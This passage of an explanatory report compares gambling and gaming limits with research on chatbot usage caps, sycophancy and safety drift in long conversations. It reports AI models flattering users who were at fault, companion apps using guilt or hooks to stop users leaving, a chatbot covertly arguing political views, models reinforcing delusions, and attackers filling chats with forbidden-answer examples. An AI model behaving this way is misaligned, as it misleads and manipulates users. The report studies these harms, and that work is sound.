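Industry-wide figures also suggest that people lost less. Excluding lotteries, total yield fell by 4.5%, or about £480 million. Covid-19 closed gambling venues for the last 11 days of the year, but at their average daily takings, the closures explain only about £140 million of the fall. These totals leave out unlicensed gambling, and they don't show whether the people with the worst problems lost less.

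Campaigners also credited the cut with reducing trouble in betting shops. GGB News' *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies* reports that shops called the police 1,803 times in 2019, down from 2,907 the year before. But 2019 included only three months under the new rule, and calls had already fallen substantially from 4,060 in 2016. The Gambling Commission named other causes, including lower crime in general and fewer betting shops.

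The Northern Territory of Australia, by contrast, loosened its rules on gambling machines. It allowed machines in hotels and clubs to accept banknotes, with up to $1,000 loaded at a time, and raised the number of machines that venues could have. Players' losses increased significantly, and *Evaluating changes in electronic gambling machine policy on user losses* attributes the increase largely to the new note acceptors. Losses therefore changed in the expected direction under both tighter and looser rules.

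### Slower online slots and smaller online stakes

After Britain's October 2021 rules on the design of online slots, the share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, according to the Gambling Commission. But people also started more sessions, so the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6%.

In 2025 Britain added limits on online stakes, £5 a spin for adults in general from April and £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier. The table shows both changes, with some figures calculated from the published totals:

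| Online slots at the largest companies | Design rules: six months before and after | Stake limits: first quarter of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million → 39.2 million | 57 million → 67 million |
| Sessions over an hour | 7.8% → 6.9% | 5.9% → 4.4% |
| Spins per session | about 182 → 155 | 136 → 124 |
| Total spins in the period | 35.6 billion → 36.5 billion | 23.5 billion → 25.1 billion |

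Sessions got shorter after both changes, while the total number of spins rose. Shorter sessions are an improvement if people used to get trapped in long ones, but less so if people now spread the same amount of play over more sessions. Some companies also changed how they measure a session in 2025 and 2026, which could explain part of the drop in session length.

Total spins and yield don't depend on how play is divided into sessions. In the second comparison, yield from slots rose by 12% and the number of active accounts by 6%, so losses per active account rose by about 6% despite the stake limits. Losses might have risen further without the limits, so this increase doesn't show that they failed.

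The limits also affect few spins directly. In the six months after the design rules, only 3.3% of online slot stakes were above £2. According to DCMS's *Government response to consultation*, operators offered stakes as low as a penny. A player who used to bet £20 a spin may now lose far less while the total lost by millions of small bettors keeps growing.

Neither comparison has a control group. The comparison for the design rules has further problems, because some companies had made similar changes voluntarily before the rules took effect and some had set their own maximum stakes. The regulator also could not compare rates of problem gambling before and after, because the health survey it relied on had changed its methods.

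The Gambling Commission and the research organisation NatCen are working on a fuller evaluation of the stake limits. The Commission expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

### Whether changing the product did more than limiting time

The £2 stake limit on betting terminals produced the clearest result of these rules. It reduced how much people could lose on each spin, much as a safer model reduces the risk in each reply. But its success doesn't prove that changing a product generally works better than limiting how long people use it.

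The £50 rule changed the same machines in the same country and achieved little. It was softer, but that may not be the main reason, since Forrest and McHale found that most players treated £50 as if it were a hard limit. The size of the change probably mattered more. Somebody who had been staking £100 a spin could stake the same total at £50 by playing twice as long. At £2, they would have had to play fifty times as long.

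China's rules were at least as drastic as Britain's for the children they covered, but the largest study mixed those children with far more adults, while the British accounts recorded the restricted games separately. If China had published playtime for verified minors alone, its limits might have looked much more effective. The comparison between the two countries therefore reflects differences in the data more than differences between the two kinds of rule.

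They also measured different things. A reduction in hours can't be compared directly with a reduction in losses, and neither measures harm. Germany adopted a monthly deposit limit, a maximum stake of €1 and a minimum of five seconds between spins as a package, so the German rules can't settle the question.

Age limits offer a better test. British gamblers aged 24 can stake up to £2 a spin online and those aged 25 can stake up to £5, but the two groups are otherwise very similar. If losses jump at the 25th birthday, the change in limit is probably the reason. Researchers could study a playtime rule in the same way by comparing players just under 18 with those just over it. The companies would have to share players' ages as well as their playing records, and some of the younger players would have to have given their real age.

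## Experiments on what chatbots say and how long people use them

In most experiments with chatbots, the researchers decide how the chatbot behaves and the participants decide how long to use it. Playtime rules and gambling limits instead restrict use and leave people to adapt. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence about the effects of a chatbot's replies than about the effects of time spent using it.

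### A month of daily conversations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, recruited 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a mode and a type of conversation. The mode was text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a new prompt every day, either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

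Questionnaires measured loneliness, how much people socialised with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But they had chosen that time themselves. In simplified form, the analysis was:

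final score = a + b × starting score + c × minutes per day + other factors

The other factors were mode, conversation type, age and gender. The number c comes from comparing people who started with the same score but chose to chat for different lengths of time. It equals the effect of time only if those people differed in no other way. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, which would raise c even if the chatbot did them no harm. A cap would reduce that person's conversations but would not remove the cause of their loneliness.

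The study also provides little evidence about heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The version of California's SB 1119 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 would by default have limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Limits like those would have restricted almost none of the study's participants.

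Every group used a chatbot, so nobody can tell how the participants would have fared without one. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, and they socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

In a randomised experiment, the chatbot's design affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Listening is slower than reading, which may explain some of the gap between text and voice, but not the gap between the two voices.

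The effects of using voice or text on well-being are harder to interpret. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, the researchers found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, although these advantages faded with longer daily use. Because voice lengthened the conversations, the adjustment compares a typical voice user with an unusually talkative text user, and the two may differ in other ways.

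With the same adjustment, people who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. The study therefore does not support the idea that keeping a chatbot off personal subjects would prevent dependence.

### Two weeks without AI

To find out what happens when people use chatbots less, researchers have to assign people to cut back. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants completely for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

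Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. For an average person, that is roughly a drop from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

The fall in loneliness is surprising because few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In written answers, about 42% of the two-week group described better social interactions, while a similar share noticed little or no change. Some had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise have asked a chatbot for.

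If that is how abstaining reduces loneliness, a daily cap would achieve much less. A two-hour limit would not stop someone from asking a chatbot for a recipe after twenty minutes' use. The benefit was larger for people who had had their accounts longer, but not for people who reported using AI for more time each day. If the harm grew steadily with hours of use, heavier daily users should have benefited more. But people estimate their own screen time badly, which makes a real link with daily use harder to detect.

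The effect continued after the abstention ended. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, those from the two-week group were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. By contrast, most of the effect of longer breaks in the Norwegian gambling trial disappeared once the breaks ended. The two-week group reported still using AI less, but the account data that some of them shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept new social habits while going back to ChatGPT.

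Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and they rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could have influenced the results. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they allowed for this. Nearly a fifth of the two-week participants who finished had broken the rule at least once, so the estimated effect is probably too small. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those most attached to a chatbot probably refused.

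Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigns chatbot users to a daily cap, a cooldown or a break reminder. Such a trial would need to recruit people who already chat for hours a day and track all the chatbots they use. Assigning half of each group to a less sycophantic model would show whether a cap still helps once the replies are better.

### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

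Trials that change a chatbot's replies are easier to run, since researchers can make the chatbot more or less sycophantic with a written instruction. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues took some of their test cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Reddit users can misjudge who was at fault, but the researchers got similar results with other human judges. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, are now old.

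The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed the user's actions and the other disapproved of them. People who talked to the endorsing version were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, and 25% more convinced that they were in the right. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving ones.

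Eight turns take only a few minutes, so a session cap would not have prevented this. A cooler tone would probably not have helped either. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers asked people to imagine themselves in a conflict and varied the reply's warmth separately from its verdict. Warmth made no significant difference to people's judgements. Similarly, in Batista and Griffiths's number-guessing experiment, an enthusiastic chatbot misled people no more than an ordinary one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence.

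The 10% figure is the difference between an endorsing chatbot and a disapproving one, so part of it may come from the disapproving version encouraging people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. However, the endorsing version was about as sycophantic as the leading commercial models, so it reasonably represents what users were getting at the time.

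Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A company that compared the two versions by user ratings or expected return visits would choose the sycophantic one, even though it made people less likely to apologise.

People who say they are willing to apologise may not do so, and people do not always act on advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a University of Bath study, found no effect on a decision with real money at stake. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred a chatbot's advice to another person's, but neither changed how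 much they chose to give. Giving to charity is very different from resolving a quarrel with a sister, so this doesn't refute the finding on apologies, but it is a reason not to treat the 10% as a forecast of behaviour.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week study of a sample that matched the American census. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. When offered a choice of reply styles, most participants chose the sycophantic one, mainly because it made them feel understood rather than because they thought its advice was better. A usage cap might slow the shift towards confiding in the chatbot, but the study didn't test this, since it varied the chatbot's replies and not how long people used it.

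A single conversation can also help, even when the chatbot disagrees with the user. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot designed to challenge people's beliefs about a breakup. A week after one session, its users were less distressed than people who had only filled in questionnaires, and a smaller advantage seemed to remain after a month. Some users found its directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. The comparison group had no conversation, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the challenges and how much from talking about the breakup.

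### What happens when a user says goodbye

A chatbot's replies can also affect when a conversation ends. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app, and then said goodbye.

On five of the apps, 37% of the responses used guilt, pressure or a hook to keep the user there. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used these tactics and was the only one that sold no premium features. A companion chatbot can evidently let users leave without these tactics, and the companies whose apps use them have a financial reason to keep users chatting.

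To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages modelled on the apps. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, on a 100-point scale, how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results:

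| Chatbot's response to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
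| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint worked best and did not make people significantly more inclined to quit. Users may therefore punish a company for a clingy chatbot but not for one that keeps them curious. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered politely, as they might with a person.

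An extra minute and a half hardly matters unless the hook restarts a conversation that then lasts another hour. The experiment stopped everyone after ten minutes, so it could not show whether this happens. Heavy users are also more exposed to such hooks, because people say goodbye more often in longer chats. Users of three chatbots, including Flourish, said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of chats overall, but the share rose in longer chats and could exceed half.

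De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the hint's effect depends on how long people have already been chatting. They randomly assigned 1,160 people to talk for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The hint kept both groups chatting for equally long after that, so cutting a session from 15 minutes to 5 would not have weakened its effect. But neither period is long enough for much attachment to form, and guilt in particular might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

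A manipulative reply could easily undo a break reminder, because a user who is persuaded to say goodbye then sees the chatbot's answer. A hard limit would end the chat whatever the chatbot wrote, and a reminder would be more likely to work if the chatbot simply said goodbye.

### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

Research on political persuasion shows the sharpest contrast between long exposure and a single conversation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

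In one of the three groups, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert argument shifted it by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

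The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the subject did come up, the chatbot's sentences about it totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. The third of participants whose usual conversations offered the most chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third whose conversations offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

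Total hours are therefore a poor measure of how much persuasion a user meets. Members of the covert group had an average of two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, so a cap that halved their use would have prevented about one of these conversations. The open argument could fit within a daily limit. Checking what the chatbot writes would be more useful, and Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could do this, because a covert instruction has to affect the replies. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it.

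These results don't show that long use is harmless. The covert chatbot's behaviour was restrained and depended on a subject that its users rarely raised. A person with a delusion may bring it up in every message, and longer use could then reinforce it far more.

The researchers measured the effect of the open argument straight after the conversation, when it was probably strongest. But some of the effect of one conversation can last. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

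### Friction within each exchange

Usage limits normally apply to a session or a day, but a company could also add friction to every message. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six ways to do this. They aimed to keep people thinking while using a chatbot, not to make them stop using it.

Each of 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs: one with each of the six designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. Chen and Gero call all six designs friction. Some of them, though, are wholly or partly model behaviour changes. After each paragraph, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. The ordinary chatbot scored 2.0, and the table shows how much each design added:

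| Design | What it changes | Gain in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers only with questions | Replies | 2.25 |
| User must write at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the message | Both | 1.92 |
| Chatbot writes one sentence at a time | Replies | 1.38 |
| Reply is visible for only 15 seconds at a time | Access | 1.21 |
| User drafts an answer first, and the chatbot comments on it | Both | 1.04 |
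| User must hold down four keys to see the reply | Access | 1.00 |

Writing without AI added 2.71, more than any of the six designs. All six also took more effort than the ordinary chatbot, and on average they took longer than writing without AI, which removes much of the reason for using a chatbot. The 20-word minimum more than doubled the time, from about three minutes to six and a half. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

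Participants later tried to reproduce what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the chatbot that asked questions, and 0.88 without AI. Only the two designs that changed just the replies significantly improved people's ability to pick out their own sentences from a list. Hiding the text made people work harder without clearly improving their results on that test. The experiment had only 24 participants and used paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, so it is too small to rank the designs with much confidence.

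Some participants found ways around the friction. One met the 20-word minimum by adding rows of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. Both did extra work, but not the kind of thinking the design was meant to encourage.

Chen and Gero had also considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because a long lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. They thought it could suit products meant to get people to stop.

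The experiment measured writing and memory, so its relevance to safety is indirect. It is most relevant to the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study who asked for one romantic message after another and sent the text almost unchanged. A chatbot that first asked what they wanted to tell their partner might leave more of the decision to them. But having to answer a question first would be an obstacle for someone in danger who needed a phone number.

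## What companies measured after changing how their models respond

Trials with volunteers rarely include many people in crisis. ChatGPT has so many users that even rare crises involve hundreds of thousands of them. OpenAI can change the model for everyone and count how often its replies fall short. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results for their own models, and outside researchers have run tests that partly check those results.

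### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

Part of the explanation is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of it without retraining. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model adapts over a long chat to the user's language, assumptions and expectations. This is useful when somebody wants help in a particular style. But if a chat contains forty replies that treat a delusion as true, they also serve as examples and make another such reply more likely. People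 who deliberately attack models exploit the same effect by filling the conversation with examples of forbidden answers. The more examples they include, the more often the model complies.

Salmani and Lewis (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that safety training mostly uses short exchanges. They found that three openly available models became much less safe when a simulated user kept pressing for harmful information.

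Early chatbots could not take in such long conversations all at once. The first ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a chat. Some current models can take in over a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The old limit was a nuisance, but it also removed whatever had gone wrong earlier from the text the model used to write its replies.

### Outside tests of conversation drift

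Nicholls and colleagues tested how much a chat's history matters by giving the same history to five models. One researcher had played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT. By the end, Lee believed that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

The researchers gave each model this conversation as if the model had written the chatbot's side. They then added a test message, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Each model also answered the test messages with only the first 50 turns of the conversation, and with no history. Human raters scored each reply's risk from 0 to 3.

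GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did more to question the delusion or direct Lee to other people when they had more history. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history. When Lee proposed cutting off his family in his first message, it advised him to block their texts, change his number and move house if necessary.

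A limit on chat length would therefore have helped GPT-4o's users but done little for Grok's. It might have made Claude Opus 4.5 less protective, because the earlier conversation contained the evidence that Lee was unwell. The invented example in which risk rises with every turn fits only some models. But the study is small, with one fictional user and a single reply to most test messages.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. The researchers had a range of models write new replies to 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies. GPT-5.4's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o.

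GPT-4o's second attempt at the conversations in those excerpts is a fairer baseline for newer models than the original replies, which scored 86.2%. The researchers chose the excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour, so a comparison with the original replies exaggerates every newer model's improvement. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose source is known.

Longer histories made the replies worse in several respects. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Even after the researchers allowed for the chatbot's own earlier lapses, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points.

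GPT-5.4 was among the models that got worse with a longer history, whereas GPT-5.2 got safer in Lee's conversation. Lee's conversation may be easier to recognise as dangerous because it escalates steadily towards an obvious delusion. Hundreds of messages from a real person probably include a lot of ordinary talk, which could make the warning signs harder to notice.

Both studies tested the models through an API, a connection for software developers that bypasses some of what the ChatGPT app adds. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants instead copied messages by hand between the app and a simulated user, which brought up conspiracy theories, manic ideas and pseudoscience over 20 turns.

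In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's kept increasing until near the end. A single score for the whole conversation would have hidden this difference in timing.

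GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, so the API results were misleading. Results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed under the same model name. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, which may explain the change. If so, this is independent evidence that the update worked.

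### OpenAI's results from October 2025

OpenAI described that update in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive reported 800 million weekly users that month, so those percentages amount to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

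These estimates don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many people would have had the same crises without it. They are also uncertain because, as OpenAI acknowledges, when a problem is this rare, a detector that wrongly flags even a tiny share of healthy users can inflate the total considerably.

More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and giving advice. The table shows three ways OpenAI measured the result. A poor reply here is one that falls short of OpenAI's own standards.

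| Subject | Fall in poor replies in real use | Fall in poor replies to hard cases, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

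The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The August model was therefore bound to score badly on them, and almost any change might have raised its score.

The clinicians found a 39% fall in poor replies, which is smaller than OpenAI's other figures imply. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would leave about a quarter of GPT-4o's rate (0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26), a total fall of about 74%. The clinicians were rating deliberately difficult conversations, which may be harder to improve, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

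The results from real use matter most, but OpenAI published only the relative change. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies dropped from 10% to 3.5% of sensitive conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide and self-harm, the fall also coincided with other new safeguards, so the change to the model may not have caused all of it.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. This seems hard to reconcile with *DelusionEval* because the two tests set different standards. OpenAI says the users in its test ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so a model may pass just by refusing. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 facilitated self-harm or violence in fewer than 1% of replies but actively discouraged it in only 63%. Recent models seem to be much better at withholding dangerous help than at discouraging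 people from harming themselves or others.

### How safety summaries work

A model that evaluates each chat separately can miss a danger spread over several. For example, someone might write on Monday about wanting to hurt a former partner, then open a new chat on Thursday to ask how to find out where a person works, a request that looks harmless on its own.

OpenAI announced a remedy in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It has four steps:

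1. In rare, high-risk situations, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about what the user has revealed. This note is the safety summary.
2. OpenAI keeps the note "only for a limited time". The announcement does not specify the period.
3. In a later conversation, ChatGPT uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. The note is separate from ordinary memory and does not personalise replies.
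4. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously, for instance by calming the situation, refusing details or suggesting something safer.

Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet delusions or emotional dependence.

OpenAI combined the summaries with new training that helps the model notice warning signs within a single chat. In tests that simulated long, high-risk conversations, safe replies increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

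These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative changes, a 50% increase could take safe replies from 40% to 60%, which would still leave four unsafe replies in ten, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is safer than its predecessor when a danger emerges from context rather than from an explicit request.

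Safety summaries could make usage limits more useful. A session cap followed by a fresh chat removes the text that makes a model drift, but also any earlier sign that the user is in danger. A summary can carry that warning into the new chat without the hundreds of messages around it.

The notes can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as a threat. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies with and without the notes, but that is an average, and the system could still have misjudged a few people.

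### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published results for Claude in December 2025. They show how much a test's result depends on whether it includes a conversation:

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversation about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
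| Real conversation about such struggles, continued midway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The older model did almost as well as the newer ones on single messages, but in conversations it responded appropriately only about half the time. For the last test, Anthropic had the newer models continue real chats that users had shared as feedback, including some that older Claude models had handled badly. This measures whether a model can recover from drift that has already happened, as when a user reopens a chat after a break.

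Recovering from sycophancy proved much harder. When Anthropic had its models continue a broad set of older chats in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of the chats may have needed little correction, since Anthropic had not selected them for bad replies. But the company thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and found that the pushback could feel excessive to users.

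Anthropic left out Claude's standing instructions in these tests to show the model's underlying tendencies. The Claude app includes those instructions and shows a banner with crisis contacts when a detector finds signs of suicidal thoughts, so the figures may understate how well the whole product works.

Outside testers broadly agree that Claude handles crises well. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis contacts when testers hinted at self-harm and held firm when they pushed back. The organisation still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because the chatbot cannot reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

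*CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety prompts, found larger differences between companies. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 7.0% of the prompts, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 31.9%. Prompts about a child's relationship with the chatbot produced the most failures. In one prompt, a teenager who found it easier to talk to an AI than to classmates asked Gemini to become a lasting character called Nyx, and it agreed.

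### Reminders and endings in Claude's long chats

Anthropic has also tried to counter drift during a conversation. In 2025, Claude's users discovered the "long conversation reminder", instructions that the software added to their messages once a chat grew long. The instructions included avoiding flattery and not encouraging self-destructive behaviour. Repeating instructions next to the newest message is a reasonable way to maintain their influence in a long chat.

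Some users hated the reminders. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, describes Claude turning abruptly from a collaborator into a critic, and argues that making the safety mechanism visible left users feeling watched. This is one person's opinion, but the design makes this reaction likely, because a trigger based on length affects someone editing a long novel as well as someone in a delusional spiral. Codependent AI, a blog about AI companions, reported a new wave of reminders in 2026 and claimed that a risk detector could also trigger them.

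Claude has also told people to go to bed, apparently without anyone at Anthropic intending it. Hundreds of users have reported this, according to *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some found it thoughtful, but Claude often got the time wrong, and one user received the advice at 8:30 a.m. A pop-up connected to a clock would avoid this error. An Anthropic employee called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix.

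Since August 2025 some Claude models have been able to end a conversation. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* explains that the feature came out of exploratory work on the models' own welfare, though Anthropic is unsure whether they have any. The company intends the feature for rare, extreme cases, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a chatbot regularly ended conversations for the user's sake.

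### The two disputes over GPT-4o

Changing a model can also make it worse for all its users at once. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

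A badly designed break reminder would annoy users but would not change the advice they get about their marriage or medication. But OpenAI could start undoing the damage within days because it controlled the model centrally.

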